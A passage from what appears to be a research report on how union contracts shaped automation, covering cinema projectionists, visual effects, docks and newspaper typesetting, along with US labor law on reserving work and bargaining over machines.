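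Employers pushed hard against the union where it remained. *United Artists Workers Picket* (Lawrence, 1996) describes a cinema chain that had locked out 36 projectionists on Long Island, its second lockout in two years. In 2001 and 2002, Local 306 agreed to shorter hours at a New York chain, City Cinemas, to help the company recover from losses. The chain then tried to give the remaining work to managers, ushers and candy attendants, according to People's World.

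A 2002 dispute near Boston shows that new technology can affect contract negotiations before it is installed. The Loews chain wanted to cut projectionists' hours because new projection technology would let them work faster, although its local theaters didn't have the technology yet. "We have to think ahead," its spokesman told The Harvard Crimson. The union offered to continue the old contract, but Loews locked the projectionists out and had managers run the projectors.

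Most of the projectionists' wage premium had disappeared before digital projection arrived, so few had much left to protect. A veteran projectionist told Marketplace (2013) that his trade had once been listed as the highest-paid industrial job in California. Nielsen estimated in 1990 that non-union staff ran the equipment in at least 60 percent of theaters, usually while also selling popcorn or managing the building. In 2004 the median projectionist working in a cinema earned $8.04 an hour, compared with $7.15 for all cinema employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2004 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.

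North America had about 330 digital screens at the end of 2005 and more than 16,000 at the end of 2010, according to the film historian David Bordwell. By the end of 2013, 87 percent of the world's screens were digital. A digital film arrives as a computer file, and the projector can start it on a timer.

Some union contracts specified when a theater switching to digital projection could eliminate its projectionist. Joe Rivierzo, a Local 306 board member, told Slate that the owner could do so once more than 51 percent of the theater had run digitally for 90 consecutive days. The clause delayed the loss of the job, but it also let the owner of a 12-screen cinema do without a projectionist while five screens still showed film.

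A stronger clause probably wouldn't have saved projectionists' jobs for long, because projectionists bargained with cinema chains, and no contract with a chain could make a studio keep sending film. The studios had their own reasons to end film. Every print cost money to make and weighed about 50 pounds, and a film opening on 1,500 screens needed 1,500 prints. Bordwell records that Twentieth Century Fox wrote to theaters in November 2011 to say it would stop supplying film prints within a year or two.

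The figures below come from the May 2004, May 2011, May 2016 and May 2023 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages*, a survey that covers the whole change.

| Year | Projectionists, United States | Average hourly pay | California | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10,290 | $9.55 | 1,880 | 670 |
| 2011 | 8,890 | $10.67 | 1,300 | 620 |
| 2016 | 5,480 | $11.90 | 280 | 190 |
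| 2023 | 2,610 | $21.06 | 290 | 320 |

The number of projectionists fell by nearly half between 2004 and 2016. Sampling error could explain the drop before 2011, but the drop after 2011 is about six times the likely error. Each estimate pools about three years of responses, so it lags behind sudden changes. Average pay rose 25 percent from 2004 to 2016, roughly in line with consumer prices.

Fewer cinema visits can't explain the fall in projectionist jobs, at least up to 2016. Cinemas employed 136,090 people in 2004 and 140,890 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so total staff grew slightly while projectionist jobs disappeared. Owners also couldn't send the work abroad, which makes projection the clearest case of computerization in film. The pandemic makes figures after 2019 hard to interpret. The bureau's survey found only 2,270 projectionists in May 2020.

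California and New York had 22 percent of the country's projectionists in 2011 but 43 percent of the projectionist jobs lost over the next five years. In Florida the number of projectionists rose from 840 to 910. Projectionists earned more than $12 an hour in California and New York in 2011, compared with $9.88 in Florida. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which employers save more by automating better-paid work. But Florida cinemas may also have kept the title of projectionist for workers who loaded digital files and swept the lobby, and state figures for a small occupation are unreliable. The union contracts may have affected who kept the title as much as they affected who kept the work.

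Some of the best-paid projectionist jobs survived. In 2023 the Los Angeles area had 210 projectionists, who earned an average of $50.17 an hour. Many may work in studio screening rooms, since Andriano-Moore lists studio projectionists among the crafts the Editors Guild represents. These jobs raise the national average, so the jump in average pay after 2016 doesn't mean that a typical projectionist got a raise.

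The remaining projection tasks mostly went to people cinemas already employed. Cinemas do not appear to have hired technicians to run the digital equipment. According to the survey, they employed 120 audio and video technicians in both 2004 and 2016, and slightly fewer repair workers in 2016 than in 2004. The number of supervisors of ushers and other service staff rose from 4,230 to 6,960, and some of them probably load the films. Two days after projectionists at a Brooklyn cinema in the Alamo Drafthouse chain petitioned for a union, the company announced that it would replace their position with a broader "technical engineer" role, according to the NYC Central Labor Council's *NYC Alamo Drafthouse Cinema Projectionists File Petition to Unionize*.

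The union did sometimes win the new work. The NLRB's *Arclight Cinemas* case record shows that projectionists at the ArcLight, a 14-screen Hollywood cinema, voted 7–0 for IATSE in a ballot counted in January 2007. IATSE said at the time that the local was already training its projectionists in digital projection and that the union's president was urging locals to expand their jurisdictions as technology changed. But even with representation and training, the union didn't get its usual terms at the ArcLight. Capital & Main's *Lights, Camera*, a later report on a protest outside the cinema, found its projectionists earning less than $13 an hour with no health or pension benefits.

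British projectionists also lost their jobs, though they worked under different labor agreements. Wallace's *Going Digital*, which draws on interviews with projectionists about the years 2000 to 2014, describes many redundancies, including among members of the union BECTU. American contract language may have affected when projectionists lost their jobs, but it is unlikely to have caused the losses.

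### Visual effects and animation

Film crews used to make most effects physically. They built miniature ships and cities, painted backgrounds on glass and set off explosions. In animation, inkers traced each drawing onto a transparent sheet and painters filled in the colors. From about 1990, artists could model a ship on a computer or color a scanned drawing with software. Physical effects survived, but studios needed far fewer miniatures, and hand inking and painting nearly disappeared.

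IATSE's contracts covered many of the people who made film effects before the work became digital. The contracts set pay and conditions for workers whom a studio hired, but studios bought digital effects from separate companies, most of which had no union contract. A model maker's contract might therefore stay unchanged while the studio ordered the finished spaceship from a non-union company. The contract didn't explicitly allow machines to do the model maker's task, but it also didn't bind the company that now did the work.

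Visual effects workers remained almost entirely non-union for about thirty years. In 2023, effects workers at Marvel Studios became the first all-effects unit to vote for IATSE, and those at Walt Disney Pictures soon followed. IATSE announced the first three contracts, at Marvel, Disney and the *Avatar* films, in 2025. Christopher Cornejo, a technical director in the *Avatar* unit, called its contract "the first ever VFX union contract" in TheWrap's *IATSE VFX Members Ratify First 3 Contracts With Major Studios*.

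Visual effects workers at Apple Studios unionized next. Lang (2026), in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*, traces the campaign to June 2024, when a large majority of 17 in-house workers signed cards asking for IATSE representation. Apple refused to recognize the union voluntarily, but the workers won a federal election 12–0 in August 2024. They got a contract two years later. The contract sets minimum pay for each job title, with annual raises tied to the main crew agreement, and guarantees minimum hours and overtime. Apple also pays into the industry's health and pension plans, with contributions backdated to January 2026.

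The Apple contract copies its AI terms from the main crew agreement, so the effects workers got the coverage that the union insiders had said was missing, with the same limits.

The contract also covers only part of the new work. The Apple unit includes supervisors, managers, coordinators, production artists and data wranglers, who record and organize information from the set. Apple employs these workers directly, but outside companies employ most of the artists who build the finished shots on big productions, and the Apple contract doesn't cover them. IATSE could use the contract's grievance procedure if Apple replaced its 17 in-house workers with AI, but it would have no contract to enforce if an outside company replaced 200 artists, unless it had organized that company too.

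Animation had a stronger union position at the start, because IATSE's Animation Guild already represented artists at the large Los Angeles studios. Its problem was more often that work moved elsewhere. The guild had nearly 6,000 members in 2024, when the New York Times reported that studios often outsourced work to non-union shops. Working from home has since left some workers outside the union too. DreamWorks' remote workers voted to unionize in late 2025, and 97 percent of those who voted approved their first contract on August 21, 2026, according to *Organizing success* (Robinson, 2026). *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract* (Lang, 2026) reports that the agreement gave them parity in pay and benefits.

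Employment figures can't show how many effects jobs computers destroyed or created. The federal category for special effects artists and animators includes people who make video games and advertisements, and no data series tracks film model makers or ink-and-paint workers. Film credits suggest that the digital workforce became much larger than the physical one as effects-heavy films became more common. But many of those digital jobs are in other countries, so they did little to help model makers in Los Angeles.

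Outsourcing was a separate cause of job losses, though digital tools made it easier. Rhythm & Hues, a Los Angeles company, filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, the same month its work on *Life of Pi* won the Oscar for visual effects. Its artists already worked on computers, so computerization can't have replaced them. Many people in the industry blamed fixed-price contracts and competition from places that subsidized film work. Television animation studios had sent much of their drawing and painting to Asia before they had digital paint.

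### Digital cameras and sound

Television stations switched from film to video much earlier than cinemas did, and the change shows the danger of defining a union's work by the equipment its members use. According to Nielsen, IATSE generally represented television workers who used film and stage lighting, while NABET represented those who used electronics, including video cameras. This division was clear while a broadcast-quality video camera weighed 100 pounds and stayed in the studio. Then portable video cameras arrived, and virtually every station closed its film department. The IATSE camera operators and editors changed jobs or unions.

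Stations still needed people to film fires and edit the footage, but IATSE lost the jobs because the union boundary depended on the type of camera. Even a rule that only IATSE members could operate film cameras would have been useless once stations stopped buying film.

Feature films switched to digital cameras later and with less disruption to union jurisdiction. On a film set, a loader put fresh film into the camera's magazines and sent the exposed film to a laboratory for processing. A digital camera records to memory cards, which somebody has to copy, check and back up. A new crew member, the digital imaging technician, handles the camera's settings and the quality of the recorded picture. IATSE's camera local represents both loaders and digital imaging technicians, so the union kept much of the new work on set.

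Laboratory workers had no such replacement, because digital footage needs no chemical processing, so IATSE had no digital version of their work to organize. Film declined quickly. Bordwell lists the closure of Technicolor's Los Angeles laboratory in July 2011, announcements by three major manufacturers that October that they would stop making film cameras, and Kodak's filing for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. IATSE also lost some bargaining power, because it had used its control of laboratories and projection to put pressure on producers.

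No official series counts loaders or digital imaging technicians, so their numbers before and after computerization are unknown. Even with a good count, crew jobs lost because a producer decided to spend less would look like an effect of the camera if the producer had also switched to video. Nielsen quotes the cinematography writers Harry Mathias and Richard Patterson, who thought video's low cost was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. A producer who chose tape because it was supposed to be cheap then hired a smaller crew with less lighting equipment and scheduled fewer days.

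In sound, the union usually got the new jobs but at lower pay. When sound films arrived, IATSE and the electricians' union both wanted to represent the sound engineers, and Nielsen writes that such rivalries often led union officials to accept lower rates to get a foothold in the new work. In 1937 the film editors' union began to represent sound editors, and it initially bargained for wages 40 percent below those of picture editors, according to Andriano-Moore. He argues that sound workers' low status has persisted, partly because their union did too little to raise it.

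Later software for cleaning up dialogue changed the work without eliminating the job. Sound editors used to remove a noise such as a clink by finding a clean version of the word in another take and splicing it in. About fifteen years before the Times article, software from the company iZotope let them remove the noise itself. A longtime sound editor told the paper that this made the work more efficient but took some of the craft out of it. The work still needed a trained ear, because removing too much noise makes speech sound unnatural. The contract didn't restrict the software, and the need for an editor's judgment protected the job more than any clause did. The same editor thought generative AI had begun to remove that protection.

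### Did contracts fail by missing the new tasks?

The claim that contracts failed because they missed the new tasks explains visual effects and television news well. It explains the other changes badly.

| Change | Who did the old work | Who got the new work | What happened to the old jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital editing | Union editors, assistants and apprentices at the major studios | Largely the same union, at first with lower rates for tape | Editors remained; nobody counted assistants separately |
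| Digital projection | Mostly non-union staff by 1990; some union projectionists | Mostly managers and other cinema staff | Nearly half disappeared between 2004 and 2016 |
| Visual effects | Many union model makers and painters | Mostly non-union companies, many of them abroad | Miniature and matte work shrank sharply |
| Cameras in television news | IATSE film crews | Mostly members of rival unions | The film departments closed |
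| Cameras on feature films | Union loaders and laboratory workers | The same camera local on set; nobody in the laboratory | Set jobs changed; laboratory work largely vanished |

The union lost most of its projection jobs while cinemas still used film. It failed to keep its existing tasks as employers won smaller crews, cities and states weakened licensing, and cinema chains locked out projectionists who resisted. Digital projection then left so little work that union coverage of it could not have saved many jobs. Suppose loading a week's films in a 12-screen cinema takes four hours. A coverage clause would guarantee four hours of union pay, where a projectionist used to work a full week.

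Contracts failed to protect laboratory jobs for a different reason. A contract can reserve a task only while someone wants it done, so even a strict rule that only union members could process film would not have protected those jobs once producers stopped shooting on film. Lighting technicians and riggers face the same risk from AI-generated scenes.

Even in visual effects, better contract wording on new tasks might not have been enough. If IATSE's 1990 agreements had covered everyone who made effects on a computer, studios could still have bought the shots from companies that hadn't signed. IATSE also had to organize those companies, and the Apple campaign took more than two years for a unit of about 17 people. The union missed the new tasks mostly because it didn't reach the new employers.

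The coverage clause therefore seems a sensible answer to the effects problem but a weak one to the projection problem. The union's strategy has changed less than the technology. When IATSE organized the ArcLight projectionists, it was training them for digital projection and trying to extend its jurisdiction. In 2024 its president, Matthew Loeb, told members to embrace AI jobs and become the experts, because "that's the way we're going to keep our jurisdiction". This can work if the new machine needs a full-time operator, as digital cameras and editing systems did. It didn't work for projectionists, because digital projectors needed somebody for only a few hours a week.

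The most important factor may therefore be how much skilled work remains after a task is automated. Editors still had to choose among shots and satisfy directors, and the computer made that work faster. The platter and the digital projector took away nearly everything a projectionist did. Contract limits on the machines caused neither outcome, because the contracts had few such limits, and the one clear staffing rule for digital projection stopped applying at the seventh screen.

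None of these changes is a good test of whether protecting one craft diverts automation to another. No craft in the record had a firm ban on computers while neighboring crafts had none, so we can't tell whether protecting editors, for example, would have led studios to digitize effects sooner. The closest case is the higher pay rate for editing film than for editing tape, but the time savings were so large that the pay gap probably had little effect.

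A similar count for AI would be harder to interpret than the one for projectionists. Cinema employment was steady while digital projectors spread, so the fall in projectionist jobs stood out. Film and television production, however, had already shrunk before AI tools could replace much of its work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) puts recent motion picture industry employment about 100,000 below its October 2022 peak.

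## What happened when dockworkers and printers reserved work

Few film crews had contract limits on computers, so it is hard to learn the effects of such limits from them. Dockworkers and newspaper printers had much stricter contracts, which specified who did a task, how many people did it and sometimes how heavy a load could be. Both unions later gave up some of these rules for money or job guarantees, so we can follow particular tasks before and after the rules changed.

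### The West Coast docks in 1960

In the 1950s, longshore workers on the Pacific coast still moved most cargo by hand, and their contract limited how quickly they could do it. A sling load, the bundle that a crane lifts, could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. If a truck driver delivered goods stacked on a pallet, dockworkers could insist on unstacking and restacking them. Other rules set the size of each work gang.

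The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) gave up these rules in October 1960. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), the text of the deal, lists the restrictions that employers could now ignore, including those on sling loads, repeated handling and gang sizes. In exchange, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund that guaranteed longshoremen pay for a 35-hour week if work ran short and gave them a lump sum when they retired. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the purpose of these benefits, to protect workers "against the impact of the machines".

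The machines came more slowly than the union expected. According to Air Freight News, the ILWU complained that employers were raising output by making longshoremen work harder. In 1963 its president, Harry Bridges, demanded forklifts and other machinery, and the employers resisted. Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule helps explain why. Suppose a gang costs $1,000 a shift and moves 100 tons, or $10 a ton, and a machine could do the work for $8 a ton. If heavier slings let the gang move 140 tons, its cost falls to about $7 a ton, which is less than the machine's. Removing a work rule can therefore delay automation by lowering the cost of labor.

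By the time containers arrived in large numbers, the ILWU had given up its best protection against them. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that members voted to pay bonuses of $1,200 to all 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next agreement dropped the 35-hour guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000. Meanwhile, the Port of Oakland was investing heavily in container cranes. In 1971 the union began the longest strike in West Coast history, partly over "steady men", who ran the new equipment for one employer instead of taking jobs through the union's hiring hall. The steady men were still ILWU members, as a coverage clause would require, but the best work now went to a small group.

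The deal also gave no share of the fund to men on the union's probationary "B" list, who did the same kind of work as full members. A union can protect its members' incomes very well while fewer people ever get the job.

### Clerks who retyped data

Marine clerks record which containers enter and leave a port. By the late 1990s, shipping lines could send most of this information electronically, but clerks often still typed it into the terminal's computers by hand. The employers wanted the data to go directly into the computers and scanners to read container numbers at the gates.

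During the dispute, in the autumn of 2002, employers locked out the dockworkers and closed 29 West Coast ports for about ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained a court order to reopen them. The union then accepted technology that both sides expected to eliminate about 400 clerks' jobs. In return, employers improved pensions and guaranteed work to the clerks who were already registered. The ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2002) covers every longshore local in California, Oregon and Washington, so no port on the coast kept the old rule and could serve as a comparison.

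The dockworkers' union cared less about keeping the typing work than about who would plan where each container goes on the ship and in the yard. Software was making that planning more important, and at some terminals non-union office staff did it. IATSE made a similar choice in 2024 when it focused on who operates the AI.

### Robots in exchange for repairs

In 2008 the union went further and accepted that robots would replace some crane and yard vehicle drivers, in exchange for jurisdiction over the machines' maintenance. The employers' group, Pacific Maritime Association (2019), described this exchange in a letter defending the automation of Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The maintenance clause covers "all present and forthcoming stevedore cargo handling equipment" and, as quoted in Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), describes maintenance as the "functional equivalent"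 of traditional dock work. Registered workers who can't find full-time work because of technology may qualify for a guaranteed weekly income.

Maintenance work can replace only some of the lost driving jobs. Suppose a yard has 30 drivers and 6 mechanics on each shift. If automation removes the drivers and doubles the number of mechanics, the yard goes from 36 workers to 12. If the 6 original mechanics belonged to another union, the ILWU could gain all 12 jobs only by taking 6 from that union.

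This happened often enough for the contract to deal with it. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2008) lists exceptions to the ILWU's maintenance jurisdiction and includes a memorandum of understanding with the Teamsters. In the association's *Letter of Understanding* (2008), both sides promised to discuss new terminals in advance to avoid disputes.

The worst dispute was over roughly two jobs. At a container terminal in Portland, Oregon, members of the electricians' union plugged in and unplugged refrigerated containers. The ILWU claimed the work in 2012, and its members slowed down cargo handling to get it. By 2015 the main container lines had left Portland, and longshore workers lost far more work than those two jobs could have provided. In 2019 a jury awarded the terminal's operator $93.6 million against the ILWU, and a judge later reduced the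 award to about $19 million.

The number of jobs automation has eliminated at the largest ports is disputed. UCLA Labor Center (2023) found some automation at three of the twelve terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and a fourth was reportedly planning it. S&P Global (2023) reported that the East Coast dockworkers' union had claimed in a video that about 600 jobs were lost there. Maersk, which runs Pier 400, replied that the number of longshore workers paid at the two ports rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022. Maersk's figure counts everyone paid for at least one hour, so it would still include someone who lost half their shifts. It also includes terminals that hadn't automated, and it covers a period when the pandemic changed cargo volumes. It therefore can't show that automation eliminated no work. The union's figure doesn't show how much work the automated terminals would have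 had without automation.

Most employers did not automate, even though the 2008 deal allowed it. Fifteen years later, nine of the twelve terminals still had little or no automation. Two reasons are the high cost of rebuilding a working terminal and political pressure against automation. Journal of Commerce (2026) describes union efforts against automation at the state and port level, even though the contract forbids the union from interfering with labor-saving devices. It also quotes a prediction that the ILWU will seek further limits on automation in its next negotiations.

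### The East Coast contract of 2025

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The contract that followed raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 by October 2029 and runs to September 2030. Its limits on technology, set out in *Master Contract* (2024) from the employers' group USMX, are much tighter than those in the West Coast contract.

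| Task | West Coast | East and Gulf coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting containers on and off ships | Employers may automate it | No remotely operated cranes |
| Stacking containers in the yard | Employers may automate it | Remote operation allowed; at least one operator per crane while it serves both ships and trucks |
| Clerical work | Data may come in electronically | No automation or AI; clerks enter and check the data |
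| Maintenance | ILWU members, with exceptions for other unions | ILA members, even if the equipment's power source changes |

The clerks' clause is the strictest rule on AI in any contract discussed so far. Trucking companies may enter their own appointments, but an ILA clerk must then enter or confirm the information in the terminal's main system. A clerk must also watch every truck pass through the gate live, not from a recording. The East Coast has therefore kept roughly the double entry that West Coast clerks gave up in 2002.

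The ILA can also enforce its rules better than the film crews can. An employer must notify the union before it buys new equipment, and the two sides have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they don't agree, a joint committee and then an arbitrator decide. An employer that violates the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop supplying workers if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation. An arbitrator under the film crews' agreement can't order a studio to stop using an AI system.

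The ban on full automation applies only to equipment "devoid of human interaction", so a crane that mostly runs itself may be allowed if a person controls some of its movements. The contract also sets no minimum number of operators for hours when the cranes are only rearranging stacks, with no ship or truck to serve.

Two other ILA clauses address problems that IATSE had with computers. One covers repair work whether the equipment runs on diesel, batteries or hydrogen, whereas the television crews' jurisdiction depended on the type of camera. The other makes ILA work less likely to pass to companies without a contract, as film effects work did. A shipping line that sells its truck chassis must make the buyer promise to keep using ILA mechanics until 2030, and the buyer must impose the same terms on the next buyer.

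Even so, the first big dispute was over whether the contract bound an employer. Norfolk's port installed automated yard cranes, which The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation* calls semi-automated, and the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025. The authority argued that it had no obligation under the contract because it hadn't signed it. A separate operating company had signed it instead, since Virginia law prohibits state agencies from bargaining with unions (Chirls, 2026, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, but the union may refile it. Chirls attributes the dismissal mainly to technical problems with the filing, whereas MGN's *Virginia Ports Prevail in Automation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the union failed to show any violation by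 the authority. The ILA had also accused an employer of automating without permission in 2024, when it suspended contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks automatically (Supply Chain Dive).

### Newspaper printers and the type nobody needed

For most of the twentieth century, newspapers set type on the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line in hot metal. A reporter typed a story, an editor marked it up, and a printer typed it again on the Linotype. The International Typographical Union reserved this second typing for its members.

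The union also protected its printers' work when type was set elsewhere. Advertisers often supplied ads ready to print, but the contract required printers to set the same ads anyway, after which they melted the type down. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) takes its title from the printers' name for this work, which they did for over a century. The rule worked like the writers' guarantee of full pay for fixing an AI draft, because a newspaper could use outside type but couldn't save any of the printers' wages by doing so.

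By 1963 the Los Angeles Times, whose composing room had no union, was using a computer to prepare type. The New York Times first aimed to switch in 1964 but did not print its last Linotype issue until July 2, 1978. Some of that delay may have had other causes, but the union clearly resisted. Bertram Powers, president of its New York local, had led a strike that shut down seven newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, and technology was one of the underlying issues. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) says the strike helped kill four of the newspapers.

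When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer later in the 1960s, the union demanded half the wages it would save. If a computer cost $60,000 a year and saved $100,000 in wages, the publisher would gain $40,000 by keeping all the savings but lose $10,000 by giving the union half. The Post's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the computer. TIME reported that the reporters' union, the American Newspaper Guild, was almost as worried as the publishers. If more papers closed, printers could work in other print shops, but reporters would have much more trouble finding jobs.

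The printers lost their bargaining power once newspapers could print without them. When they struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper still produced two million copies a day. In July the union agreed to let the Times and the Daily News automate fully. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that in return, the publishers guaranteed jobs to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times.

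The guarantee protected current printers but did not preserve the trade, because publishers did not have to replace anyone who left. If 5 percent of the Times's 810 printers left each year and the paper hired no new ones, 485 would remain after ten years and 290 after twenty, without any layoffs. The typographical union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987.

For a few years, printers had work in the new system, typing text into computers and pasting strips of printed type onto pages. But once reporters wrote on terminals connected to the typesetter, printers no longer had to retype their stories. Staff who took classified ads by phone, whether or not they belonged to a union, could also enter the ads directly. Later, editors laid out pages on a screen, which eliminated the pasting. Machines did part of the printers' work, and the rest became a small addition to other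 people's jobs. Saunders worries about the same kind of change in film, where producers could use AI to do the design themselves.

### What happened to the neighboring work

The newspapers provide good evidence that a contract can delay automation. Computers took over the same task about a decade later in New York than at a large non-union newspaper, although two cities are a small sample. A delay like this is enough for contracts to affect which jobs are automated first.

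The East Coast contract's ban on remote ship cranes probably hasn't changed the order in which dock work is automated, at least so far, though it would be easy to assume it had. The contract allows remote cranes in the yard, so employers will probably automate the yard first. But the Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals, which are allowed to automate either, also automated their yards and kept people in the ship cranes.

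Those terminals also show that a human step doesn't always protect the steps beside it, though Demirer and colleagues' model shows how it can. A person in a crane lowers a container to the dock, and driverless vehicles take it away. The human step didn't protect the drivers, because the handover is simple and a machine doesn't need to understand what the crane operator did. A make-up artist's work depends much more closely on a live actor.

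There's little sign of diversion in either trade, but neither is a good place to look for it. To find it among newspapers, a researcher would have to check whether New York publishers automated their pressrooms and mailrooms sooner than publishers who were free to automate typesetting. On the docks, the clearest harm to other workers came from the ILWU's claims on their jobs. Mechanics and electricians lost work to other people under the 2008 bargain, so this isn't diversion as defined earlier, but another union's successful negotiating still left them worse off. Reporters were harmed too, because the printers' strikes and rules made newspapers more likely to close.

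These results also may not apply directly to film. A ship has to dock somewhere, and the ILA controls nearly every port on its coast, whereas a studio can move a production abroad or buy shots from a non-union company. Dock and newspaper employers bought expensive machines for particular tasks, but a general AI system can work on scripts, budgets and drawings, so protecting one of these tasks could affect the others more than a ban on ship cranes affects a truck gate. Both unions struck their best-known bargains when employers already had machines that worked, while the writers won their terms before anyone knew how well AI could write a screenplay.

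### When a union may lawfully reserve work

Disputes like these produced much of the American law on which tasks a union may protect. The National Labor Relations Act lets a union pressure its own employer but generally bars it from pressuring other companies, for example by making its employer stop buying from them. A rule that reserves work can pressure both the employer and other companies.

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Woodwork Manufacturers v. NLRB* (1967). Carpenters in Philadelphia customarily cut the holes for knobs and hinges on the building site, and their contract let them refuse to install doors that a factory had already cut. When a contractor bought such doors, the union told its members not to hang them. The Court rejected the door manufacturers' claim that this was an illegal boycott, because the carpenters were trying to keep work they already did.

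The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2023) sets out the two-part test that followed. The agreement must aim to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done, and the employer must have the power to give them that work. The Court applied the second part strictly in 1977, in a case where a contractor's pipefitters refused to install heating units that came with the pipes already fitted. The customer had specified those units, so the contractor had no power to give the pipefitters that work, and the union lost.

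The first part came into dispute when containers moved much of dockworkers' piece-by-piece cargo loading to inland warehouses. The ILA won rules that required its members to pack and unpack certain containers near the ports, and companies that used other workers challenged them. In 1980 the Court held that the labor board should look at the work dockworkers did before the change, not at who did the new version. In 1985 it upheld the union's rules. A union can therefore claim the modern equivalent of its members' old work, so IATSE could probably bargain for control of AI-generated concept art at a studio that makes its own concept art.

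Winning in court didn't keep the work on the docks. Federal shipping regulators struck down the container rules in 1987 under a different law. The 2025 contract still includes the rules, along with damages of $1,000 for each container that breaks them, but it also says that "any chance of reacquiring the work" would require workers paid at local competitive rates. Employers instead pay four royalties, the first dating from 1960, which now total $4.50 for each ton that ILA members don't pack or unpack. On a ten-ton container, the royalties come to $45, while the contract's minimum crew of two would earn a total of $432 for four hours of unpacking at the current top wage. The royalties give dockworkers a share of the gains from containers but remove only about a tenth of the saving in wages, whereas the writers' rule removes nearly all of it.

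The courts extended the same test to a new terminal in Charleston, South Carolina, which opened in 2021 with non-union state employees running the cranes. The ILA sued two shipping lines for using it. A labor board judge concluded that the union wanted new work, since its members had never run the cranes at that terminal. The full board ruled that the relevant work was loading and unloading along the whole coast, and that the lines controlled it because they chose where to dock. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *South Carolina State Ports Authority v. NLRB*.

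For film, the second part of the test is the more serious obstacle. A studio that makes its own effects can assign them to union members. A small company that a streaming service hires to finish a film with AI-generated backgrounds may not have that choice, and union pressure on it could be illegal, as the pipefitters' was. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* looks at industry-wide bargaining as a way to give workers more influence over AI. Such bargaining would make it less important which company does the work, because both would be under the same terms.

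A union may also lawfully insist on work that the employer doesn't need. In 1947, Congress prohibited unions from making employers pay for services "not performed or not to be performed". Newspaper publishers argued that this covered bogus type. In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled that it didn't, because the printers did set the type, even though it was useless. A rule requiring four illustrators on every large film would therefore probably be lawful if the illustrators did some work.

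### When an employer must bargain over machines

A union without a task boundary in its contract may still have a right to negotiate before an employer replaces its members. *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964) concerned a manufacturer that dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the change was mainly about labor costs, which a union can address in bargaining. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the decision did not require bargaining over investment in labor-saving machinery, which he considered a matter for management.

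*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) narrowed employers' duty to bargain. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and laid off the staff who worked there. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of that decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. Employers must bargain over a decision of this kind only if the likely benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court expressly left automation to be judged on the facts of each case, and it has not settled the question since.

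A union that bargains over a decision might be able to offer lower pay or different hours to keep the work, but bargaining over effects starts after the employer has decided, so the union can ask for little more than severance, retraining or transfers. The crew contract's side letter preserves bargaining over AI's effects, which is the weaker right.

A union may also give up its right to bargain over a subject by signing a contract that already covers it. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that a contract does this only if it waives the right clearly and unmistakably. The board's previous standard let an employer act alone if the change fell within the general scope of a clause. The old standard would help studios, because the crew agreement uses broad terms to preserve their right to use new technology.

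The board has become less sympathetic to unions since then. In February 2025 its acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew a 2022 memo that had sought limits on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026, and the board was expected to reconsider many Biden-era precedents, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the first precedent the board reversed, that September, was about disciplining workers for outbursts, so the 2024 waiver rule was still in force at that point. If the board returns to the older standard before IATSE negotiates in 2027, the union will have more reason to put any right to bargain over AI into the contract.

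## What statistical studies of unions and automation find

The docks and the newspapers are only a few cases, and each union bargained in unusual conditions. Economists and sociologists have also studied unions and automation statistically, across hundreds of plants, cities and regions. Most of these studies cover industrial robots and measure unions crudely, usually by the share of workers who belong to one. They are still better evidence than the cases on one question, which is whether protecting a union's members from machines leaves other workers worse off.

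### Whether automation hit well-paid jobs hardest

Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to test their model's prediction that firms automate high-rent tasks first. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were immigrants, then estimated what share of its tasks each group had lost. They started with industries where labor's share of income fell as firms bought robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery, and assigned the losses to the groups that did the routine work there. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

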